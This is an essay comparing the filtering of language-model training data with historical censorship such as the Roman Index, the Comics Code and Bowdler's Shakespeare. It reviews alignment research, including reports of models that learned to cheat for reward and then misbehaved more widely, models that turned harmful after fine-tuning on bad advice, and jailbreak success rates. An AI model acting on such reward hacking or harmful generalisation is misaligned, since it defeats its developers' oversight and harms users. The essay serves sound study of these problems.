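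| Training text | Before post-training | After, with no such instruction | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 4. The gap widened again to 10 points when the researchers told both models "You are an AI assistant." On the held-out questions, adding those words raised the unfiltered model's rate of bad choices from 29% to 39%, but the filtered model's only from 25% to 26%. This fits the idea that the unfiltered model had learned from the web to predict bad behaviour from anything called an AI. The filter's benefit after post-training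 also depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout started out worse than the unfiltered model but ended up better. A model trained on the same kind of examples only during midtraining stayed worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that early exposure may help a model form a clear concept of bad behaviour, which post-training can then suppress. However, the first model had already begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and they could not explain why.

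### Does a model need to know about bad conduct?

Milton's complaint about untested virtue has a more practical counterpart for models. Post-training can steer a model away from bad behaviour only if the model can tell which behaviour is bad, and much of the web's discussion of this is in the text a filter would remove. A model that had never read about cheating on tests might cheat less often at first, but if it found a way to cheat during reward-based training, it would have less reason to treat this as wrong.

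*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that shows how what a model has read about cheating can affect what else it learns from cheating. A model that learned to cheat for reward in training began to misbehave in other ways too. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers had also trained the model on documents that broke the link between this sort of cheating and bad character.

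Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the objection with offensive language. They began with a toy model that had to represent twelve patterns in a space of only four dimensions. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in that space. The researchers defined the entanglement of pattern *i* as its closest overlap with any other pattern:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

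where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Twelve directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions, and even the best arrangement leaves an average entanglement of about √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. When the toy model saw a pattern rarely, that pattern was badly entangled with the others. As the pattern became more common, its entanglement fell sharply. If a full-sized model stores the idea of an insult in this tangled way, any attempt to suppress insults will disturb unrelated ideas as well.

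They then trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, the corpus cleaned with Shutterstock's word list, and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text the same. The table compares training with no 4chan text to training with 10%, using prompts designed to provoke offensive replies. An automatic service scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100.

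| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts some of a model's internal activations away from the direction that represents toxic language as the model generates text. The model trained on 4chan text was ruder than the other model before correction but politer after every kind of correction, though the benefit was small when the correction used only example answers. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. Adding 4chan text beyond about 10% to 15% generally didn't help further.

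This result supports the objection for one bad habit in one small model. It also suggests a reason to filter, because the model trained on 4chan text was worse whenever it was not corrected, which matters if a user can undo the correction. Li and colleagues also tried 200 attacks designed to make the models give harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% against the model trained with it. With so few attacks, the gap could be due to chance.

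*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already reported that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but worse at recognising it.

### Explaining the bad text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues compared removing training data with several ways of adding to it. They used language models and a small classifier to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and gave them all the same safety training, after which the models seemed about equally safe. The researchers then trained them a little further on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training by accident, and counted how many harmful requests the models obeyed.

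| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages, plus harmful ones rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

A typical rewrite began with a web page offering a picture postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. The model still learns that lynchings took place and that people sold pictures of them, but the text it learns this from also condemns what happened.

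Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this was because it had never seen harmful requests and so had not learned how to respond to them. But their filter also removed mildly sensitive pages, which must have included a lot of harmless history and news. The experiment doesn't show that a narrower filter would have had the same effect.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in filtering, found in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model that had read only what each drug does could work backwards to name a drug that would cause a chosen injury, even though every page on that subject was missing from its training data. Removing all mention of injuries prevented this but made the model much worse at answering harmless medical questions. The result concerns what a model can work out more than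 what it is inclined to do, but it limits how far developers can rely on a filter for bad conduct.

### Notes in the margin

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gave models something like the refuted objections that McGuire gave his students. They left the harmful pages in the corpus and had another language model write a comment in about 10% of all documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the text. Each one judges the preceding passage in the first person, according to a written list of values that the team calls a constitution. Each comment follows the same special marker that later introduces the assistant's replies, so the model learns to associate the commenter's voice with its own role.

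The experiment compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had no comments in its training text. A filtered version did not learn to predict the harmful pages, which made up 5.5% of the text. Other versions had comments throughout training, near the end, or both. All versions had the same post-training.

The test used moral dilemmas written by other researchers. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Each choice counts as a win for one value over another, so reporting the fraud is a win for truthfulness over care. The researchers used these wins to rank sixteen values, much as chess federations rank players.

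The filtered model had the same priorities as the unfiltered one, with learning and creativity at the top. The models trained on comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice first. They also chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments, an improvement that filtering didn't bring. Adding comments only near the end of training didn't change the ranking, but it did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers.

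Minder and colleagues filtered out pages about all kinds of harm, whereas Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI. Both teams tested how a model thinks an AI should act. A model seems to learn little about that from a page of abuse by an ordinary person, and more from a page about what AI systems do. This may be why only the filter for discussion of AI changed the answers, although the experiments also used different models and questions.

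The comments seem to have worked best when they were in the first person and the model also learned to predict the harmful pages they judged. In smaller test runs, third-person comments and plain summaries barely improved the model's grasp of the constitution compared with no comments. The same was true of first-person comments when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful pages themselves.

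These are early results. In a smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, scores on the dilemmas improved by only about 2 points. The gain may keep growing with scale, or one of the two figures may be unusual. The researchers also measured choices by the probability the model gave to each written option, because their models often hedged or refused when allowed to answer freely. The worries about Tice and colleagues' questions therefore apply here too.

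### Why examples may matter more than absences

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant. On this account, a developer who wants a good assistant should make sure the corpus contains good characters to select from, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI.

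A simplified calculation shows why removal might then do less than addition. Suppose the word "AI" brings several characters to mind, each with a certain weight. The chance of a bad choice is

P(bad) = Σ (weight of each character) × (chance that this character behaves badly).

Suppose a villainous machine has a weight of 0.4 and behaves badly 80% of the time, while an ordinary person has a weight of 0.6 and behaves badly 20% of the time. The model then behaves badly 0.32 + 0.12 = 44% of the time. If a filter removes the villain completely, only the ordinary person is left and the rate falls to 20%. If the developer instead keeps the villain and adds enough stories of a loyal machine to give it 80% of the weight, and the loyal machine behaves badly 2% of the time, the rate falls to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 44%, or about 10%. Removing villains can make the model only as good as the characters who remain,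 so adding better characters can improve it further.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Tice and colleagues found before post-training. The account also fits the effect of the words "You are an AI assistant" on their unfiltered model, and the advantage of first-person comments over third-person ones. It has more trouble explaining why the model that read bad examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, since more villains in the training data should have made it worse. One could reply that post-training can more easily steer a model away from a sharply drawn villain, but then the account could explain either result afterwards and predicts little beforehand. Its proponents say in a forum version of *The persona selection model* that they are unsure how completely it explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

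The account also explains why so few invented documents were enough to have an effect. A reader learns what dragons are like from a small number of stories, because most books don't mention dragons. If a model learns about AI in the same way, documents making up 1% of the corpus can outweigh all the other text about AI.

### Corpora that governments and time have filtered

Researchers can also study text filtered by someone other than an AI developer. Governments that censor the web remove some pages and publish many others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares a collection of 118 million state media articles with the web text used for training. In some languages with little text online, state media makes up a large share of the total, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur, spoken mainly in western China. State media in different countries can also teach opposite lessons. For example,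 Russian and Ukrainian outlets take opposing positions on Crimea.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in the title. If a model describes a government more favorably in that government's own language, the cause may be the state's articles in its training data or the absence of articles by critics. A censored web combines both effects, as Chinese schoolbooks and the Great Firewall did for students. To separate them, researchers would have to train one model without the state's articles and another with the critics' articles restored. An opinion about a government is also closer to a belief than to a general disposition, since a model could repeat praise of a ruling party and still be honest about everything else.

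Developers can also filter a corpus by date. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model from April 2026, was trained on text written before 1931, although some later facts leaked in. That text should contain the opinions about empire, race and women that were common in print at the time, but few of the later arguments against them. If text alone forms a model's attitudes, Talkie's answers should reflect those opinions.

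A few startling replies would not prove this, since almost any model will produce a shocking sentence if people ask often enough. A fair test would put standard survey questions, each worded in many ways, to the old-text model and to a model of the same size trained on an equal amount of modern text. The researchers would also need to check that the old-text model hadn't picked up modern manners from modern example conversations during post-training. The pages that leaked facts about later events may also contain later opinions.

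### How much does post-training decide?

Minder and colleagues think that post-training selects a character but cannot give the model values it did not learn in pretraining. Their best evidence is that raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% made the models much better at refusing harmful requests but hardly changed their answers to the moral dilemmas. The models trained on comments from the start did better at every share.

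They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The models with early comments still cited that article about a fifth as often as before, while the model without comments never did. This shows that the models with early comments retained something from pretraining, but it may only be knowledge of the article, since a model cannot cite an article that was absent from its training data.

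Minder and colleagues also found that the improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers in post-training had the same style and values as the earlier comments. With ordinary answers, it largely disappeared. The assistant could therefore use values learned in pretraining, but post-training determined whether it did.

Tice and colleagues also tested the smaller Olmo 3 model, which is about the size of their own. It could not have been trained on their invented documents, because they used larger Olmo 3 models to write some of them. After post-training, it made bad choices on only 15% of the matched questions, about the same as the 13% for their model trained on good examples. Olmo 3 was trained on about ten times as much text and had more thorough post-training. The comparison does not show which of these explains its low score, but it does show that a developer can reach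 a low score without adding such documents.

Later training can also undo what pretraining achieved. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and all four began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Neither the filter nor the good examples prevented this. After training on bad financial advice, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, another 700 million tokens of harmless training, on programming and multiple-choice questions, left the differences between the models largely unchanged.

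The timing of the added text matters too, but the results conflict on how. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them at the very end of pretraining, whereas Minder and colleagues found that comments added late had no effect on the moral dilemma results. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they began removing and rewriting harmful text. Models often resisted misuse best when this began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining, although an earlier start made them easier to steer towards safe answers. The documents that Tice and colleagues added were close to their test questions, which may explain why adding them late was enough, and a general change of outlook may take longer to learn.

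None of these experiments used the long reward-based training that leading developers now give their models. That training could weaken or strengthen what a model learned from the corpus. The models were also small, and Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once. They report margins of error of one or two percentage points, but these come from asking the same model in eight ways, so they do not show how much a second model trained on the same text would differ. Training each model costs about $35,000, so other groups could repeat the comparison several times to find out whether the filter's four-point advantage after post-training is real.

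## What did the removals cost, and who bore the cost?

Removing text does harm even when it achieves its purpose, often to people other than the readers the censor had in mind. Two economists have estimated how much the Roman Index harmed Italian scholarship. The harm from the American Comics Code and from filtering training data is harder to estimate, but there is good evidence about who was affected.

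### Italian scholars under the Index

In the fifteenth century Italy led Europe in learning, and by the eighteenth it had fallen well behind. Historians have blamed the guilds, plague, war, the shift of trade to the Atlantic, and the Church. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimated how much of the decline came from book censorship. They listed 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1749. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions of the same work, in WorldCat, a catalogue covering thousands of libraries, and checked whether the Church had banned any of the scholar's books.

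| Period | Median publications, Italy | Median publications, Great Britain and Ireland | Italian scholars with a banned book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 5% |

The bans fell mainly on leading scholars. Among scholars active between 1470 and 1539, the median for those whose books the Church later banned was nearly 1,200 publications, compared with 93 for all scholars. By the last period the medians were about 170 and 27. The gap may have narrowed because the most able people had moved to safer subjects, or because the Church had changed its targets. The Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci, for one, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

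A ban did not always ruin the writer. The Church banned work by the poet John Barclay in 1608, but the pope later invited him to Rome, where he lived from 1616 until his death. The Church even banned several works by Jacobus Hyacinthus Serry, a member of the Congregation of the Index. Much of the harm therefore fell on later scholars, who had fewer good books to learn from.

### How a small cut could have a large effect

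Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate that cost. It treats each 70-year period as one generation and divides books into those that conform to Church teaching and those that do not. Each generation goes through four steps:

1. Authors read books of both kinds, in the proportions that the previous generation printed.
2. Each author takes the best book of each kind and tries to improve on it, which produces two possible new books.
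3. A printer publishes the more valuable of the two.
4. The Church removes a share *β* of the non-conformist books before the next generation can read them.

If *m* is the share of non-conformist books in one generation, the share in the next is

m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²].

The squares appear because a common kind of book has two advantages. It is probably good, since printers chose it so often, and new authors come across more of it. The more common kind therefore tends to become even more common. Without censorship, non-conformist books increase their share if it starts above 50%. If the Church removes 18% of them, their share needs to start above 1/(2 − 0.18), or about 55%.

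The model fits the data best with a removal rate of 18% and a non-conformist share of 52% in 1470–1539, which lies between those two tipping points. The formula then gives roughly these shares:

| Period | No censorship | 18% of non-conformist books removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in Italy in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher. It would have been 4.88 instead of 3.40, which corresponds to about 130 publications instead of about 30 and would have put Italy slightly ahead of Britain. About half the loss came from having fewer books to learn from, and the other half from authors and printers moving to conformist work, which was worse on average.

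Italy also became poorer over the same period, so scholars could buy fewer books. If incomes had not fallen, the average logarithm would have been 12% higher by the model's estimate, a much smaller gain. Plague and war did even less lasting damage, because city populations and scholars' lifespans had recovered by the last period.

These are estimates from a model, and they changed between the working paper and publication. In the working paper, Blasutto and de la Croix (2022) estimated a removal rate of 19%, a fall in the non-conformist share from 51% to 24%, and a 34% reduction in average log publications. The comparable published figure for that reduction is about 30%. When they varied their assumptions and sample, the gain from having no censorship ranged from 27% to 59%.

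The model's weakest point is that nobody counted the non-conformists. The data show only how many scholars had a book banned, and Blasutto and de la Croix estimated the number of non-conformists largely by assuming that the Church always caught the same share. The result is also very sensitive to the tipping point. If the true share of non-conformists in 1470–1539 had been 49% instead of 52%, the formula would have predicted a decline even without censorship. In the model's favour, it reproduced Britain's rise fairly well with a lower starting point and no censorship, even though it had not been fitted to British publications after 1540.

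Publications are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a popular poet may count for more than a mathematician who wrote one important treatise. The estimate is good evidence that censorship contributed to Italy's decline, but much weaker evidence about how large the contribution was.

### Printers who obeyed and cities that did not

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, measured the effect on printing more directly. They compared printers' output of books by banned authors with their output of books by other authors, before and after a local index appeared. After the University of Paris issued its index in 1544, the number of books by banned authors fell by more than two thirds relative to the number by other authors.

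*The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) reports that printers obeyed more often near a town that had issued an index. They also obeyed more often where many nearby places were named after saints, which the researchers used as a sign of local piety. Owners of Copernicus's book obeyed much less often, and almost none outside Italy corrected their copies. Readers could ignore a decree at home more easily than printers could in shops that officials could visit.

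The researchers also traced where famous Germans were born and where they died, as a rough guide to where they grew up and where they worked. Cities that kept printing banned authors attracted more of these famous Germans. Some of what obedient cities lost therefore went to other cities, so Europe as a whole lost less than the obedient cities did. But a lively city might attract both clever people and daring printers for reasons unrelated to the Index. The 2021 paper also reported that cities printing more banned books grew faster, but a later draft by Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023) leaves that result out.

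### The Comics Code

American comics publishers censored their own work. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, and the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for crime and other problems among the young. The publishers feared regulation, so in October they adopted the Comics Code. A New York magistrate, Charles Murphy, ran the office that checked each comic before it went to press and put a seal on those it approved. Most wholesalers would not carry a comic without the seal.

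The code's rules included the following:

- Good must always triumph over evil, and criminals must pay for their crimes.
- Stories must not create disrespect for police, judges or government officials.
- Vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead may not appear, and no title may contain the word "horror" or "terror".
- Love stories must emphasise the value of the home and the sanctity of marriage.
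- No comic may ridicule or attack a racial or religious group.

The last rule should have favoured "Judgment Day", an anti-racist story by Al Feldstein and the artist Joe Orlando that EC Comics first published in 1953. An astronaut from Earth visits a planet of robots that wants to join a galactic republic. He turns the planet down because the orange robots keep the blue ones in worse jobs and a worse part of the city, although the two kinds are identical inside. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and readers see that he is black.

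EC submitted the story for a reprint after the code office had rejected another one. As Feldstein and EC's publisher, William Gaines, later told it, Murphy said the astronaut could not be black. When they refused to change him, Murphy asked them to remove the beads of sweat from his face. Gaines threatened to make the dispute public, and the story ran unchanged in an issue dated early 1956, the last comic book EC published before it turned to magazines. If this one-sided account is accurate, the problem was Murphy, since nothing in the code excluded black heroes.

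The comics code did hurt a worthwhile story in 1971. Marvel Comics had written a Spider-Man story warning readers about drugs, at the request of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The code office refused its seal because the story showed drug use at all. Marvel published it without the seal, and the publishers' association soon relaxed the rule. The office had treated a warning against drugs like an advertisement for them, and a blocklist that removes a medical leaflet as pornography makes the same mistake.

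In *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008), David Hajdu reports that the number of comics titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956. He also lists more than 800 writers, artists and others who never worked in comics again. Children were also turning to television, so the Comics Code was not the only cause. The losses fell mostly on people who made crime and horror comics and on their readers, many of whom were adults.

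The removals harmed those people to guard against a danger that Wertham had exaggerated. Carol Tilley, a scholar of children's reading, compared his book with his case notes after the Library of Congress opened his papers to researchers in 2010. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she showed that he had altered quotations, combined cases and left out other explanations for young people's troubles. For example, he linked a 13-year-old girl's truancy to her love of comics, but did not mention that she belonged to a gang and had run away from home.

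Tilley's findings discredit the best-known evidence that comics were harmful, though they don't prove that comics were harmless. Wertham himself disliked the code. He wanted a law against selling violent comics to children, which would have left adults free to buy them.

### Whose pages does a word list remove?

Murphy could read a story before he objected to it, but the Shutterstock word list used to filter the C4 corpus removed pages without anyone reading them. Dodge and colleagues (2021) used a statistical tool to estimate the dialect of each page. They found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in White American English.

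Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read samples of 50 removed pages containing the word "lesbian" and 50 containing "gay", and judged 22% of the first sample and 36% of the second to be neither offensive nor sexual. Those pages were over-removal, but most of the removals in these samples were arguably what the list's users wanted. The dialect figures are less certain, because the tool assigned fewer than one page in a thousand to either minority dialect.

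In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues tested whether newer filters do the same. They ran four filters on sentences from 102,727 English web documents: the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs from the Hatebase project, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT. They also tested three guardrails, which are programs that check users' questions to a chatbot and its answers. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and sentences mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people.

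| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The Shutterstock list, for example, flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. The other three filters showed little difference or a slight one in the opposite direction. A developer who replaced the Shutterstock list with the Dolma classifier would probably avoid most of this bias before training, but a guardrail could reintroduce it when people use the model.

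The rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Suppose the filters flag 100 out of every 1,000 sentences about each group. The Shutterstock list flags 77 of those 100 sentences in one group and 48 in the other, and other filters flag the rest. The list's rates would differ widely even though both groups lost the same number of sentences. The audit therefore shows which systems react to transgender mentions, but not how much more text about transgender people a whole corpus would lose.

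The most extreme figures concern Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning people or countries from the region, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Stranisci and colleagues do not give the number of sentences, only a minimum of 50 for each region they analysed. There must have been at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them, and one sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more. But hundreds of sentences can come from a few websites. The Shutterstock list is made up mostly of sexual words, and the region includes Mexico, so a rate near 100% would be less surprising if many of the sentences came from pornographic sites advertising Mexican women. Checking this would require reading the sentences.

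The audit's two student reviewers would have kept most of the sentences the filters flagged, and their comments suggest who would lose out if those sentences were removed. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information (76 sentences), expressed political opinions (54), or represented a group of people (37).

Some people might be glad to see sexualised text about themselves removed from a corpus, but the removal can harm them later if it leaves a model worse at handling text by or about them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that methods for making a model less toxic also made it worse at predicting text, especially African American English and text mentioning minorities.

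### Models that cannot recognise an insult

Filtering can also make a model less useful to the people the filtering was meant to protect. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered at different toxicity thresholds. The more toxic text they removed, the less toxic text the models generated, but the worse the models became at identifying it. Removing the least toxic pages instead made the models better at identifying toxic text.

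A company that wants a polite assistant might accept this trade-off, but one that wants a model to moderate a forum probably should not, because users would see the insults the model missed. Developers often want one model to do both jobs. They could keep the toxic text and teach politeness in post-training, as Li and colleagues did with text from 4chan, or train a separate model for moderation. A separate model costs more, but the developer would bear that cost rather than the forum's users.

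Longpre's models were small and are now several years old. A larger model might learn to recognise insults from the few that a filter misses, or from news reports and novels that describe them, so the loss may not be the same size in current models.

### Do large models need filtering at all?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) suspected that developers filter for quality only because they lack the computing power to learn from everything. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half the text and the strictest 2%. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, some of it educational.

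The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text once they had trained for long enough. The researchers then mixed in extra web pages with the words in random order, and after enough training a model with 330 million parameters usually did better with the scrambled pages than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected.

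Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the training data contain *ρ* separate patterns of strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and a model has room for only *r* of them. The smallest error it can reach is

error = σ²(r+1) + … + σ²(ρ) + noise.

A small model learns the strongest patterns and gets the others wrong, so junk can crowd out something useful. If *r* is at least as large as *ρ*, the model fits every pattern and only the noise remains, so the junk doesn't displace anything useful.

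Raw text would outperform filtered text only with a huge amount of computing power. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that raw text would overtake one common filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important until then, but their prediction extends far beyond the much smaller experiments it is based on.

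The study also filtered text for quality, not values. The researchers did no post-training and did not test how any model behaved. A large model may learn to predict cruel text without becoming worse at predicting kind text, but that would not show which kind it will produce when someone asks for advice. The study does suggest that removing text makes a large model somewhat less capable, even when the text looks worthless. Its filters removed between half and nearly all of the text, so a values filter that removes a few per cent should reduce a model's ability much less.

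### What would it have cost to leave the text in?

Defenders of removal can fairly object that these estimates leave out its benefits. The Congregation of the Index was trying to save souls, and a cardinal might have thought that was worth having fewer publications. Nobody can measure that benefit. The publishers who adopted the Comics Code also expected something worse if they did nothing, since several cities and states had already tried to restrict comics by law.

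Developers can measure both the costs and the benefits of filtering, and sometimes the benefit is clear. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter took little compute to run and did not noticeably harm the model's performance on other subjects. Before any correction, the model that Li and colleagues trained partly on 4chan was ruder than the one trained without it. The people most likely to suffer from such a model include the groups whose pages a crude word list removes, so keeping everything also puts them at risk. Stranisci and colleagues worry that others will use their results to argue against limiting hate speech, and say they want better filters.

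A formula in Mohri and colleagues' paper shows what "better" means. It applies to questions with a right answer. Let *P* be the share of the relevant text that supports the right answer, *T* the share of this good text that a filter keeps, and *F* the share of the bad text that it keeps. The reduction in the model's error is

gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) · F/T).

The gain is positive only if the filter keeps a larger share of the good text than of the bad. Suppose it keeps 80% of the good text and 40% of the bad, so that F/T is 0.5. If half the text on a subject is bad, the gain is −ln(0.75), or about 0.29. If only 5% is bad, the gain is −ln(0.975), or about 0.03. A filter that keeps 50% of the good text and 60% of the bad makes the model worse in either case.

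Values are harder to score than facts, because people disagree about which text is good. But the same reasoning favours narrow filters for subjects where much of the text is bad. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues improved their model's choices by removing talk about AI, since the web has many stories about villainous AI. It also suggests that filtering with a word list can harm a model's understanding of gay or transgender people more than it helps, if the list removes ordinary pages about them as readily as abusive ones.

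Developers already have more precise tools than word lists, including classifiers that check what a blocklist has flagged and filters that remove single sentences or tokens. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often a list flags text about different groups, and consult members of those groups about how the training data represents them. As a first check, a developer could sample a few hundred removed pages that mention each group and pay readers, including some from that group, to mark the pages they would have kept.

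## How were the choices judged later?

Readers who check a filter's removals will judge them by the standards of their own time, and later readers may disagree. Critics praised the *Family Shakespeare* for most of a century before its editor's name became an insult. Other removals, such as the withdrawal of Nazi schoolbooks, still have very wide support. People who changed their minds could usually restore a book's missing text easily because somebody still had a complete copy, but restoring text to a trained model is harder.

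### How Bowdler's name became an insult

Harriet Bowdler's first *Family Shakespeare* got only three reviews. One critic approved, one thought the cuts unnecessary, and one joked that nothing short of blank pages would do. Her brother's complete edition of 1818 also attracted little notice until 1821, when two leading magazines quarrelled over it. *Blackwood's* called it "prudery in pasteboard". The *Edinburgh Review* defended it in a passage about the distress of someone reading aloud who sees an indecent phrase almost too late to avoid it. King quotes the passage in *How Historical Catchphrases Work*.

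The quarrel was good publicity, and publishers brought out new editions every few years until the 1880s. Rivals copied the idea, and readers could choose from seven other expurgated Shakespeares in 1850 and nearly fifty by 1900. In 1894 the poet Algernon Swinburne, whose own early poems had scandalised reviewers, wrote of Bowdler that "No man ever did better service to Shakespeare", because Bowdler had made it possible to give the plays to imaginative children.

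The verb "bowdlerize" appeared within about twenty years of the 1818 edition, and for a long time it was not necessarily an insult. Opinion turned in the early twentieth century. In 1916 the writer Richard Whiteing compared Bowdler to a baby playing with shears and argued that children should learn to face the facts of life. *The Nation* said Whiteing was exaggerating, but agreed that public taste had broadened and that the word had lost its respectability as a result. By 1925 hardly anyone used the *Family Shakespeare*. Noel Perrin, who wrote a history of expurgated books in 1969, attributed the change to Freud's psychology, feminism and the mass media.

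Adults judged the edition differently because they had changed their minds about sex, not because they had learned how it affected the children who read it. Nobody had compared those children with children who read the full plays, so neither Swinburne nor Whiteing knew whether Bowdler's cuts had made anyone better or worse.

Bowdler's reputation eventually became worse than his book deserved. Two well-known American journalists, Michiko Kakutani and William Safire, accused him of changing Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!", a change that Thomas and Stephen Bulfinch actually made in an American edition of 1865. King argues that "bowdlerise" is now a catchphrase that both describes an edit and condemns it, so critics can dismiss a new edition by associating it with an old one. Critics could dismiss AI developers' filters in the same way, but calling a filter "bowdlerization"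 doesn't show that it removed anything valuable.

### The end of the Index

The Catholic Church published the last edition of its Index in 1948. In December 1965 Pope Paul VI reorganised the office responsible for it, explaining in the Vatican's *Integrae Servandae* (1965) that promoting doctrine would now defend the faith better. People then asked whether the Index still applied. In June, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Notification regarding the abolition of the Index of books* (1966) said that it no longer had the force of church law but remained "morally binding", because it warned Christians about writings that could endanger faith and morals. NZPA-Reuter's *Banned Books* told newspaper readers that reading a listed book was no longer illegal for Catholics but was still a sin.

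The Church continued to judge books. The June notice relied on Catholics' "mature conscience", but also confirmed that bishops could examine harmful books and prevent their publication, and that Rome could publicly reprimand authors. Some Catholics wanted to keep the two church laws that banned certain books and punished people who broke the ban. The cardinals refused in October, and the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Decree regarding canons 1399 and 2318 no longer in force* (1966) lifted the penalties people had already incurred.

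Neither document says that any listing had been a mistake. The Church had removed Copernicus's book from the Index individually more than a century earlier, but when it changed its method in 1966, it did not review the remaining books one by one or revise its earlier verdicts.

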